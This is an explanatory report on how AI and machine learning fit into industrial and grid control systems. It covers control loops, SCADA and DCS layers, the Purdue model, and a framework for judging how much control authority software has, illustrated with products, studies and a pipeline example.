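# AI Control of Power Grids and Industrial Systems: Advice, Approval and Direct Actuation

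## How control loops run grids, pipelines, water works and plants

Power grids, pipelines, water utilities and process plants such as refineries and paper mills depend on automatic control, in which machinery measures a physical quantity, compares it with a target, and adjusts a valve, pump or generator to close the gap. Companies are now adding machine learning to that machinery. Some of the new software only forecasts or recommends, leaving the decision to a person, while some changes what the equipment does. Telling the two kinds apart takes some knowledge of the older control systems, because the new software mostly works through them. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from office IT.

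### The feedback loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures a quantity, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

This is a closed loop, because each result feeds into the next correction. The 2023 guide to securing OT from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes it from an open loop, where established settings fix the output whatever happens (a pump on a timer, for instance), and from manual mode, where people do all the controlling. A closed loop can correct for unexpected changes. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its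 outputs stay near their setpoints. The valve needs repeated adjustment, for example, because demand for water varies.

Most controllers compute the correction with a rule called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. Li, Ang and Chong (2006), in *Patents, software and hardware for PID control*, put its share at more than 90% of practical control systems. The rule is short:

u = Kp·e + Ki∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

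Here e is the error (the setpoint minus the measurement) and u is the signal to the actuator. An engineer chooses the gains Kp, Ki and Kd, which set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the error's rate of change.

For example, a controller using only the proportional term might regulate the level of a tank with a setpoint of 5.0 m. If the level is 4.6 m, the error is 0.4 m. With a gain of 25 percentage points of valve opening per metre, the controller adds 25 × 0.4 = 10 points to the inlet valve's fixed starting position, or bias. If the bias is 40% open, the valve goes to 50%.

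Now suppose customers are drawing so much water that the valve must be 45% open to match demand. At 50% the tank fills, and the valve closes gradually as the error shrinks. At 4.8 m the correction is down to 5 points, the valve is at 45%, and the level stops rising. The tank will stay 20 cm below its target for as long as demand remains at that level. Doubling the gain would halve the shortfall, but the gain can't be raised indefinitely, because a process takes time to respond and a controller that reacts too strongly to outdated readings will overshoot and oscillate.

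The integral term removes the leftover error, and the textbook chapter *PID Control* explains why. A constant error would keep adding to the accumulated error, so the signal to the valve would keep changing. The loop can therefore settle only when the error is zero. In the tank, with an integral gain of 1 point per metre per minute, a shortfall of 0.2 m at first opens the valve by another 0.2 points each minute.

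The derivative term limits overshoot by effectively extrapolating the error along its current slope. If the level is rising towards its setpoint at 0.1 m a minute, a derivative gain of 20 reduces the valve opening by 2 percentage points before the tank overfills. The derivative term also magnifies measurement noise, so engineers filter it.

Industry arrived at these terms by fixing one problem after another. According to Skogestad, the large continuous chemical plants of around 1920 began with one operator per valve, which soon became impractical. The first automatic controllers could only switch on or off, which made the process swing. Proportional controllers fixed that but left the steady error of the tank example, so someone had to keep adjusting the bias by hand until manufacturers found a way to reset it automatically. Taylor Instrument sold the first general-purpose controller with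 all three terms in 1939.

### Loops that command other loops

In cascade control, common since the 1930s, one controller sets the target for another. A tank's level controller, for example, can send a flow setpoint of 30 litres a second to a second controller, which adjusts the valve until the flow meter reads 30. If pressure in the supply pipe drops, this inner loop restores the flow in seconds, before the tank level has moved much. *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026) describes a dryer in which a moisture loop sits over a temperature loop and an airflow loop sits over a fan-speed loop. An optimiser above these loops calculates the most efficient air temperature and airflow and sends them down as setpoints.

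Cascades work only if the inner loop is much faster than the outer one. Skogestad's rule of thumb is at least four times faster, and preferably ten. A simple inner loop completes about 98% of its move after four of its own time constants, so the outer loop can be tuned as if the inner loop had already reached its setpoint. At a ratio of three or less, the two loops start to interfere with each other.

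Whole plants follow the same pattern. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a scheme in which economic decisions set production levels every few hours or days, a supervisory layer turns those decisions into setpoints, and a regulatory layer of PID loops carries out the setpoints within seconds. In practice, according to the lecture slides *Supervisory control*, industry rarely uses automatic economic optimisation, and manual control remains common.

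Control loops on the grid run at a wider range of speeds. When a short circuit sends damaging current through a line, a protective relay has to detect it and trip a circuit breaker before the equipment is ruined. Most modern relays decide in about 5 milliseconds, and the fastest designs in 2, according to *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development* (Dagle and Schoenwald, 2021). Relays use local measurements because a round trip to a distant control centre would be too slow and too easy to interrupt. Utilities don't require human approval for these actions because no person could give it in time.

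Governors, the speed controllers on generators, also act locally. When grid frequency falls below its nominal value (60 hertz in North America), each governor raises its plant's output in proportion to the drop. Like the proportional term in the tank example, this leaves some error. A control-centre program called automatic generation control corrects the remaining error, taking new readings about every four seconds and adjusting the participating plants. Human operators respond more slowly, over tens of minutes to hours according to Johnson's (2023) workshop slides on power systems. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) explains that operators at the US grid company call on the cheapest plants first and add more expensive ones as demand grows. Day-ahead markets settle much of the schedule a day in advance.

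If every communication link involved in frequency control failed, Dagle and Schoenwald write, there would be no immediate blackout. Power plants would keep running at their last setpoints, and the governors would keep sharing changes in load. But frequency would be hard to manage, and the risk would grow the longer the links were down.

### What each system can command

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer near the equipment. It reads sensors and drives actuators directly, but only those connected to it. PID control is one of its standard functions. In a small installation, the PLC may be the entire control system and run with very little human involvement.

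A distributed control system (DCS) covers a single site, such as a refinery, a treatment works or a power station. Its supervisory controller sends setpoints to controllers around the plant, and those move the actuators. A DCS controls nothing outside its site, so a power station's DCS has to exchange data with the grid's control system to match output to demand.

That wider system is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Operators of pipelines, water networks and transmission lines use it to monitor and command equipment spread over long distances. In an example from NIST, the control centre polls its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends new setpoints when needed. A PLC or similar device at each site controls the equipment directly, and many field devices have enough local logic to act without instructions. SCADA can therefore start a pump a hundred miles away, but it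 cannot regulate anything that changes faster than its polling and radio links allow.

Grid control rooms also have an energy management system (EMS), the software for monitoring, analysing and controlling the transmission network. Some EMS tools only analyse the grid and others control equipment, so "AI in the control room" could mean either. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes two analysis tools. The state estimator works out load and generation at every location, including places where a meter has failed. Contingency analysis tests whether the grid would stay within limits if a given component were lost. Automatic generation control, also part of the EMS, controls equipment directly by adjusting the output of generators.

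The operator's screen, or human-machine interface, sends only the commands that a person gives it. Operators and engineers use it to change setpoints, controller parameters and even the control algorithms. Control-room staff want to keep this power. Cassiadoro and colleagues list several conditions that a new tool must meet before staff will accept it, including the ability to take manual control when the tool malfunctions.

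Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites use safety instrumented systems, which have a narrower function than any of these systems but can override the ordinary controls. A safety instrumented system uses sensors, logic and actuators solely to bring the process to a safe state when a reading such as pressure or temperature crosses a preset threshold. It cannot run the plant or improve its output. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in one could not disable the other, but some newer products let the two exchange data.

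### Automation and machine learning

None of the automation described so far needs machine learning, and most of it is older than its operators. Much of it is fixed logic that takes a set action when a set condition occurs, but the effects can still be very large. On the Pacific AC Intertie, the lines that carry power between the Pacific Northwest and California, losing a line under heavy southward flow triggers an automatic scheme that cuts hydroelectric output in the north and trips water pumps on the California aqueduct in the south. Engineers studied the event beforehand and armed the response. Other fixed logic disconnects customers if grid frequency falls far enough. In North America, the first stage acts before frequency drops to 59 hertz.

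Conventional automation can also optimise. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the process to predict the effects of different series of moves. It scores each series by how far it would leave the process from its setpoints, with a penalty for large moves, and chooses the best one that stays within stated limits. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Industry has used MPC since the mid-1970s, mainly in refining and petrochemicals. MPC can perform clearly better than PID where variables interact. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), MPC outperformed PID in all five test scenarios on a simulated distillation column at its normal operating point.

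Some of this is called AI, which is fair under official definitions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, defines AI to include any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments. It names ladder logic, the traditional programming style of PLCs, as a form of AI without machine learning. Under that definition, a pump interlock from the 1970s qualifies, so the claim that AI controls a plant could be true even if the plant has nothing newer than relays.

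Machine learning is the more informative category. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data, whereas a PLC program follows rules that people wrote. The distinction is not quite sharp, since engineers usually fit the simple linear model inside an MPC controller to plant measurements. But they choose the model's form and the limits on its use, and they can inspect its few coefficients. A large neural network is much harder to inspect, and CISA warns that this makes errors harder to diagnose.

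Most machine learning in operations consists of narrow predictive models, which take in numbers and output a number or a label, such as tomorrow's demand or the likelihood that a bearing is failing. A large language model responds to text with text, usually with some randomness, so it can give different advice when shown the same list of alarms twice. An agent is software that can also initiate actions, often chosen by a language model. Any of these could be added to an existing hierarchy of control loops. For instance, a learned model might supply setpoints in place of an economic optimiser and leave every PID loop below it unchanged.

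*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) presents a simulated chemical plant that includes all the layers. Eight ordinary loops regulate the process. Above them, a language-model agent reads alarms and acts as an operator would, for example by starting a standby pump or lowering throughput. Eleven independent safety functions can stop the process, and the agent cannot bypass them. Across 20 fault scenarios, the plant stopped 18 times without the agent. With the agent and a check on each action it proposed, the plant stopped between five and eight times for three of the four language models.

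The fourth model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, did worse, and the type of check made a large difference. The plant stopped 13 times when the model ran unchecked, seven times when fixed rules screened its proposals, and 15 times when a language model judged them. The plant was simulated, and a real one would have faults that the simulator did not include. Still, the results suggest that conventional logic remains useful beneath a new AI agent.

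## What counts as control authority

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built software that recommended energy-saving settings for the cooling systems in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version with the same purpose. Only the later version had control authority, because it applied the settings directly.

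A system has control authority when its output can change the state of equipment without a further independent decision. The output may be a number, a command or a file. It can change equipment indirectly, for instance by giving a new target to a controller that then moves a valve. A decision counts as further and independent only if someone makes it after the output appears and has a real ability to refuse the output. A PID loop doesn't meet this test, because it drives the process toward whatever setpoint it receives.

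An intruder's software can have control authority too. Authority that the equipment's owner has knowingly granted is called sanctioned authority.

The name given to a system's outputs is a poor guide to its control authority. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) calls its software's outputs "recommendations", but a building's control system received them, checked them automatically and passed them on to the equipment. A reader might reasonably have assumed from the word that they went to an operator first.

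### Five questions about authority

Authority comes in degrees. Five questions give a fairly full description of it:

1. What does the output write to: an actuator, a setpoint, a controller's tuning, a schedule or an alarm limit?
2. Who must approve it or can stop it, and in how much time?
3. What operating envelope (fixed limits on value and rate of change) bounds it?
4. What takes over when it fails?
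5. How much of the physical flow does it govern?

Writing to an actuator is the most direct kind of control authority, but not always the greatest. A schedule can determine which pumps run all day, while a valve command moves only one valve. Changing an alarm limit moves no equipment, but it can keep an operator from learning that something is wrong. In the simulated distillation column of *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a language model never wrote to an actuator, but it had authority because the control layer below followed the new purity targets it set every five minutes.

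The power to approve an action differs from the power to stop it, because an action that needs approval waits while the operator is busy, whereas one the operator can only stop goes ahead. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. That happened on the Boeing 737 MAX before two fatal crashes, when software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor and neither crew managed to cope with the movements in time. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, required a redesign in which safe flight after any foreseeable failure of MCAS would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

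MCAS also had a poor operating envelope. According to AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed*, the original specification let it move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. By the time Boeing delivered the aircraft, the limit was 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's total travel. Each command added a fixed amount regardless of the stabiliser's current position, and MCAS could issue another command five seconds after the pilots had trimmed against the last, with no limit on the total movement. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) notes that MCAS started as a minor system for rare situations and gained authority during development, which is a reason to check the envelope of the finished system as well as the specification.

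Software can also obey limits on its commands more reliably than limits on their results. Luo and colleagues gave their software 59 limits on its actions, which it could always obey, and 24 limits on later sensor readings, which it could only try to predict.

In Google's data centres, conventional control rules on site take over when staff switch the AI off. A simpler fallback is to hold the last accepted setpoint, as power plants would if frequency control lost its communication links.

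The share of the flow that the software controls depends on where it sits. A model that controls one of ten equal parallel pipes governs about a tenth of the flow, while one on the main pipe governs all of it. The share can also depend on the kind of action. Luo and colleagues let their software start and stop chillers but not choose the order in which the chillers took turns, because the effects of that choice play out over weeks.

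Many published scales reduce control authority to a single level. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, use five levels for software that maintains online services, from offline analysis to a "bounded closed loop". They reviewed 22 systems built on language models and found that 14 only gave advice, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could make changes. They assign levels by what each system did when tested rather than by the size of its model, which seems right. But the top level could include both a controller allowed to make small changes to one pressure target and a controller that runs a whole pipeline within limits.

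### Automation, autonomy, accuracy and influence

Automation is the broadest of these notions. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a definition that covers any device or system that does all or part of a job a person did or could do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such jobs into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that fully automates the first three still has no control authority if a person has to carry out the action and is free not to.

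A highly automated plant with a good override can still leave its operators with a lot of control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues that automation and human control can vary separately, and criticises older scales for treating them as a trade-off.

Autonomy is how much a system can work out for itself. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) defines it as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. The read-only investigators in Zhao and colleagues' review have some autonomy, since they choose which data to look at next, but they have no authority over the services they investigate. A system can also have authority over some tasks but not others. At the third of the four levels in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), ground software deals with faults without human approval but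 must submit its mission plans to people.

Control authority doesn't depend on accuracy. A bad model wired to a valve has more authority than an excellent demand forecast on a screen, which has none. Accuracy on past data also isn't a very good reason to grant authority. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) trained two kinds of model on data from a simulated chemical plant. Both fitted the measurements closely. But when an optimiser used them to choose the most profitable setpoints, the worst model that included known physics lost close to 30% of the available profit, and the purely data-driven kind lost more than 50%.

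Luo and colleagues found a related problem in real buildings. The old controller had kept many settings constant throughout the historical data, so a model could predict energy use well without taking those settings into account. That is harmless in forecasting, but a controller has to predict the effects of its own actions.

Influence is the hardest to separate from authority. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) proposes an assistant that leaves people responsible for decisions in the control rooms of RTE, the French transmission operator. It also warns that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely on the system too heavily and lose their expertise. Such an assistant might determine most of what happens on the grid without having any control authority.

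### A pipeline example

Suppose a model sets the target outlet pressure for a gas pipeline that supplies a town. It may choose a target between 4.0 and 4.6 bar and change it by at most 0.1 bar every ten minutes. The target goes directly to a PID loop, which moves a valve. An operator can switch the model off at any time, and the loop then holds the last target. An independent trip, which the model cannot alter, shuts off the supply if the measured pressure reaches 6 bar.

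The model needs six moves to raise the target from 4.0 to 4.6 bar. If it makes the first immediately, it makes the sixth 50 minutes later, so an operator who checks the screen every half hour has a decent chance of catching a bad trend partway. The model can make 144 moves a day, enough to swing the target from bottom to top and back twelve times. The envelope allows this, although it would be hard on the valve.

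The envelope prevents the model from setting a target of 4.7 bar or changing the target faster than allowed, but it doesn't limit the pressure itself. If the valve sticks open, the pressure can rise well past 4.6 bar. The trip exists for that sort of failure, but it doesn't correct a poor target within the permitted range. If the town needs 4.4 bar on a cold evening and the model sets the target to 4.0, someone has to notice that it is too low.

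If the range is widened, the model could raise the target to 5.9 bar. The full climb takes three hours and leaves the target only 0.1 bar below the trip pressure, so a slight overshoot would cut off the town's gas. The model could then cause a shutdown using only permitted values, even though it has no shutdown command.

Suppose instead that the range stays at 4.0 to 4.6 bar but the model can write to the trip setting. It could raise the setting to 9 bar, leaving the pipe unprotected against a stuck valve. It could also lower the setting below the current pressure, which would shut off the supply at once. The ten-minute limit would not prevent this, because the shutdown wouldn't go through the pressure target. Of the three changes, this one adds the most authority, and someone who looked only at the pressure range would miss it.

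In the final case, the trip is out of reach again, and the model's changes are approved by silence. Each change appears on the operator's screen and takes effect unless the operator objects within five minutes. An attentive operator can veto any change, but if the operator is busy with an alarm elsewhere, the model moves the pressure as before, only five minutes later. The model has therefore kept nearly all of its authority. Requiring explicit approval would remove that authority, because the pressure would then stay unchanged if the operator didn't respond.

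In commercial products, a setting can determine whether an AI agent acts directly or waits for approval. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a page in the industrial software company's manual, a new agent carries out every action immediately by default. Customers can choose which actions need approval and how long the agent waits for a reply.

### Hard cases

A thermostat has control authority because it switches a heater on and off without anyone's approval. Sifakis classes it as automated but not autonomous, since it follows a fixed rule towards a fixed goal. Its authority involves no learning and is limited to one heater and a temperature that a person chose.

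Software that retunes PID gains has authority if it writes them to a live controller, even if it never chooses a target. In the earlier water tank example, a tenfold increase in the gain would fully open the valve in response to a shortfall of 0.4 m. Such software can still rank low on scales of autonomy. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) puts automatic tuning scripts at level 1 of a five-level scale, but the scale measures how much a system can do without people, not how much damage a bad value could cause. If an engineer has to review the gains first, the software is only advisory. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) recommends checking gains from a language model before applying them, even though the model did well on a benchmark.

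A neural network used only as the process model inside MPC is harder to classify, because it predicts how the process will behave while a conventional optimiser chooses the move. According to Xiao and Wu's chapter in *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), researchers have used machine-learned models in MPC for crystallisation, reactors and the production of hydrogen from methane, though industrial use still faces obstacles. The controller as a whole clearly has authority. The network seems to share in it, even though it never issues a command, because the optimiser calculates the best move on the assumption that the prediction is right. Fixed limits on the valve would hold however wrong the network was, but a limit on a future temperature would hold only if the network's prediction was good enough.

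An operator may type in every number the software recommends, as operators did in one trial of a learned controller. On a strict reading, the software has no authority, because a person could have refused each time. That reading is fair if the operator has the time and information to judge the number, and can refuse it without getting into trouble. Otherwise, the operator is only relaying the software's numbers to the equipment. Where to draw the line is contestable, and it depends on how people behave in the control room, which a flow diagram doesn't show. Manual entry does make some practical difference. Google's data centre staff complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, which led to a version that controlled the equipment directly.

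An agent that writes control code for an engineer to install has no control authority unless it can also send updates to the controller. The code itself gains authority only when it is installed. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) is an example of work on generating control strategies. The engineer makes one decision to install the code, but the code may then act millions of times, including in situations that neither the engineer nor the agent considered. If the engineer installed the code without understanding it, it is debatable whether the engineer made an independent decision at all.

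Automatic checks are the last difficult case. In the distillation study, a safety gate tested each proposed target by running a simulated copy of the column 30 minutes ahead. If the result broke any of nine constraints, the gate substituted the last accepted target. At one operating point, this cut the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.774 with the same language model proposing the targets. Although the gate can reject targets, it is better to count its check as part of the envelope than as an independent decision, because it applies fixed rules and any target that satisfies them takes effect. The language model therefore still has real authority, but the gate makes it much narrower.

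That answer works less well when the checker is another language model, which can refuse a proposal for reasons that nobody wrote down in advance. Whether its decision is independent depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, and the definition alone is not enough to determine that.

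## Where machine learning sits in the layers of industrial control

Engineers usually describe an industrial site as a stack of levels, with sensors and valves at the bottom and office computers at the top. Guidance on AI in industry often uses this stack to show where a model belongs. A system's level gives a fair idea of how quickly it must respond but is a poor guide to its control authority, because software near the top can move valves and software near the bottom may only raise an alarm.

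### The Purdue model and ISA-95

The stack is usually called the Purdue model. Theodore Williams and a team at Purdue University published it in 1992 as part of a larger method for designing industrial enterprises. Mustard explains in *Excerpt #2*, from a book on industrial cybersecurity, that the levels divide up functions, not physical machines. Higher levels work over longer timescales. A controller at level 1 may act several times a second, while a business system at level 4 may plan a month's production.

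CISA and its partner agencies used the Purdue levels in December 2025 to show where AI appears in critical infrastructure:

| Level | What it contains | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual readings |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
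| 2 | SCADA, DCS and operator screens | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as production management and historians (databases of past readings) | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes; analysis of plant and office data, for example to detect threats |

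People often confuse the Purdue model with ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to the Purdue project's website, PERA, Williams was an early member of the ISA-95 committee, which drew on parts of the model. But ISA's *Enterprise-Control System Integration* (2025), the current edition of the standard's first part, has a narrower scope. It describes the functions on each side of the interface between levels 3 and 4, and the information that passes between them. For example, a business system might send down an order for 40 tonnes of product, and the plant might report back that it made 38.

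The Purdue model is now used mainly to divide networks. SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* presents it as a way to decide where to separate industrial systems from office systems. A site can follow ISA-95 closely and still have a badly divided network, because agreeing on what a production order contains doesn't determine which computers may connect to a controller.

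### What the agencies' table shows

According to CISA's summary of the table, predictive models are typical at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Speed partly explains this split. A small classifier can run inside a PLC, whereas a large language model usually needs far more computing power and takes longer to answer. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet OT's strict timing requirements, and that this matters more when they take part in control.

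The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it can't show how common any of them is. It also gives little information about how much authority the models have. At levels 2 and 3, every example produces an alert, a prediction or a recommendation. The examples with the most direct effect on equipment are at level 1, since a model that balances loads or maintains a safe state presumably has to change how equipment operates. These are also among the smallest models in the table.

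The table has no example of a model at level 3 sending setpoints down to the plant, though this kind of control is possible. The software that Luo and colleagues tested did much the same in commercial buildings, where it sent cooling settings to the building's own control system.

### One signal down and another up

Suppose a refinery has a furnace that heats oil before distillation. Once an hour, an optimiser at level 3 uses a learned model to work out the most profitable temperature for the oil leaving the furnace. In one run, it raises the target from 348 to 352 °C and sends the new value to the DCS at level 2. The DCS raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C a minute, so the change takes eight minutes. At level 1, a controller reads the temperature twice a second and adjusts the fuel valve, a level 0 device. By the end of the change, the valve has opened from 42% to 45%.

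During those eight minutes, the controller makes 960 adjustments and the optimiser makes none. But those adjustments only serve to reach the 352 °C target that the optimiser set. If the optimiser sets targets for 20 furnaces, it moves 20 fuel valves and has control authority over all of them, even though it sits two levels above the nearest controller.

If an operator at level 2 has to accept each target first, the same optimiser is only advisory. Nothing about its level has changed.

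Mustard does not object to software at higher levels choosing setpoints, but argues that in a resilient design the control loop has to stay local. Each level should be able to keep working without the levels above it, and if level 1 fails, the plant must either run safely without it or shut down. In the refinery, the furnace would stay at 352 °C if the optimiser crashed. But local control would not protect the plant against a bad instruction from the optimiser. If the optimiser sent a setpoint of 380 °C, the DCS and the controller would move the furnace towards that temperature unless the operating envelope excluded it.

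Signals can also travel upward. For example, a sensor on a pump measures vibration, a PLC reads it, and the SCADA system passes it to the historian at level 3. There, a model estimates that a bearing will probably fail within 30 days. On the business network, a language model includes the estimate in a weekly maintenance report, and a manager decides whether to replace the bearing.

Neither model has control authority here, but a mistake could still be expensive. CISA describes a similar fictional case, in which a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and gives premature replacement of equipment as the risk. A missed failure could be worse. In either case, the model's output is a document that someone has to act on.

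The arrangement is easy to change, though. If the maintenance software automatically took the pump out of service whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold, the model would gain authority over the pump while staying at the same level.

### Assistants inside control systems

Since 2025, suppliers have been adding language models to control products in several ways. The most cautious approach is an assistant for operators. Emerson sells one for Ovation, its control platform for power stations and water utilities. According to Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, the Ovation Virtual Advisor answers questions in ordinary language, searches plant records and suggests causes and remedies for faults. Newer Ovation AI Agents guide operators through tasks such as start-up, shutdown and managing alarms.

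Emerson places this software beside the control system and outside the control loop. Although it is called an "agent" and can read operating data, Emerson states that it does not directly control the process. An operator who follows it through a start-up may still rely on it heavily.

Some suppliers have tried to agree on a common limit. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing based on research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at the North American grid reliability body NERC, with a working group that included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. It proposes a "bright line" under which generative AI should not control high-consequence systems autonomously, but may advise a person who makes the final decision. The group treats other machine learning more leniently because it can be deterministic, meaning the same input always produces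 the same output.

Determinism seems a weak basis for separating narrow models from language models, although it makes software easier to test. A deterministic model can be wrong in the same way every time. A language model with its randomness turned off gives much more repeatable answers but is no better at running a power station. The better argument is that a narrow model has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it over most of the conditions it will meet. That argument would also exclude some large predictive models.

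### AI that writes control code

Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent, sold for factory automation, works on the plant's control program instead of on the running plant. It writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices. It completes this engineering work but does not run machinery, though the title of one Siemens announcement, *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026), might suggest otherwise. Siemens launched the agent in April 2026, and the number of paid licences more than tripled between July and October.

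In November 2026, Siemens extended the agent to SIMATIC PCS 7, a DCS for industries such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals. Engineers on PCS 7 projects start with spreadsheets that describe thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, and copy much of the data into the control system by hand. The agent picks a template for each device, fills in settings such as alarm limits, and checks the result against the source data. It can also explain existing logic, for instance by tracing how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown system. Siemens estimates the agent could save 20% to 60% of the time on some tasks. The chemical company BASF is among the first to test it.

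Eigen for PCS 7 has write access to the engineering project but not to the running plant. Engineers review its changes and decide which ones to install. This review can keep errors out of the plant, but how many it catches depends on how thorough it is. Checking every alarm limit on 3,000 devices will use up much of the time the tool saves, while an engineer who checks only a sample may install a wrong limit.

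Other companies' tools can put the barrier in a different place, even for the same Siemens software. *TiaCommander MCP* connects AI assistants to TIA Portal, Siemens' programming environment for factory controllers (PLCs), and supports both programming and deployment. Another connector, listed in Glama's *Best Siemens MCP Servers*, requires approval before it imports changes to a project and never downloads anything to a PLC. Even with the same language model, an engineer's choice of connector would help determine whether the model's code could reach a machine.

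### Tool interfaces to SCADA

Both of those connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI application to find and call the tools a program offers. In Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, for example, a user types "Stop motor 3" and the software converts the request into the address and command that a controller understands. How much authority the AI has depends on the tools an MCP server offers, not on the protocol. A server may offer only a tool for reading temperatures, or it may offer one for stopping motors.

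The server for Siemens' WinCC OA, a SCADA product, can write to the control system. One of the sample requests in ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server* is to set a pump's setpoint to 50%. Other tools can change or delete alarm settings, or start and stop parts of the SCADA software. ETM professional control warns that changes directly affect the connected industrial processes and recommends testing them in a safe environment first.

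Customers can make the server read-only by leaving the write tools out of a settings file, and the instructions give an example beside the warning. But the sample settings in the later set-up steps include the tool that writes values, with read-only monitoring below it as an inactive alternative. Someone who copied those settings unchanged would give the assistant write access to the plant.

Siemens also publishes a design that connects this server to language models in the cloud, including Claude and Gemini, and lists "controlled execution of operational commands" among its functions. This design lets a model outside the plant, at the top of the Purdue stack or beyond it, send commands to a SCADA system at level 2. The model's location fits CISA's description of where language models typically run, but unless a person has to approve each command, the model has far more authority than a reader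 of the table would expect.

Ignition, a rival SCADA platform, lets its users decide how much access a model gets. Inductive Automation (2025), the company behind it, announced an MCP module in September 2025 and released an early version in February 2026. According to Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access*, the module comes with no tools. Engineers write a script for each one, and the model can read or write whatever the scripts allow. The suggested test setup exposes every tool in a project at once. If that setting stayed in place after testing, a script that someone later wrote to open a valve would become available to the model too.

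Early users seem more interested in building software than in running equipment. In a survey of people who downloaded the module, about 80% wanted agents to help with project development, such as writing scripts and building screens. Inductive Automation plans a full release in February 2027, with some tools of its own.

Research on these interfaces has mostly tested the connection rather than the model's judgement. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP adapters for three common industrial protocols, with settings that block writes. It reports 870 trials against simulated equipment. All 480 ordinary trials succeeded, and the adapters returned a clear error message in all 210 trials with a deliberate fault. The researchers fixed the sequence of commands in advance to make the results repeatable, so no language model took part.

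One of their safety checks also shows that a technical limit may give little protection. The adapter for Modbus, an old and widespread protocol, rejects any number outside 0 to 65,535, the range a Modbus register can hold. This stops a corrupted value but would let through a dangerous heater setting that fit in the register, so someone who knows the process has to set the operating envelope.

### Whether the levels are obsolete

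Critics of the Purdue model argue that plants no longer fit its layers. A sensor can send readings straight to a cloud service, and CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?* (2022) observes that complex data flows can confound layered diagrams.

Mustard replies that the critics have mistaken a hierarchy of functions for a map of equipment. Moving inventory software to the cloud changes where it runs, but not what it does or how quickly it must respond. The model also doesn't require data to move up one level at a time. A vibration sensor may send data directly to level 3 if engineers secure the link.

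Monchinski (2025), who chairs the ISA-95 committee, goes further towards a less strict hierarchy in *The ISA-95 Part 1 Update*. Monchinski describes levels as logical boundaries around systems that exchange data, and writes that ISA-95 doesn't need them in any particular order. That works for a standard about information, but Mustard's rule that each level must survive the loss of those above it requires an order.

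The reply is convincing about functions, and it explains why engineers still find the levels useful for deciding what must keep running when a connection fails. It is less convincing about security, the main use of the Purdue model today. A firewall separates machines, but a smart valve with a built-in machine learning model and a cloud connection may combine functions from levels 0, 1 and 4 in one device, where no firewall can separate them. CISA still calls the Purdue model widely accepted, and it remains a sensible starting point for dividing a network, but the owner of such a valve also has to find out what the cloud service can change.

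## Learned controllers that move valves in process plants

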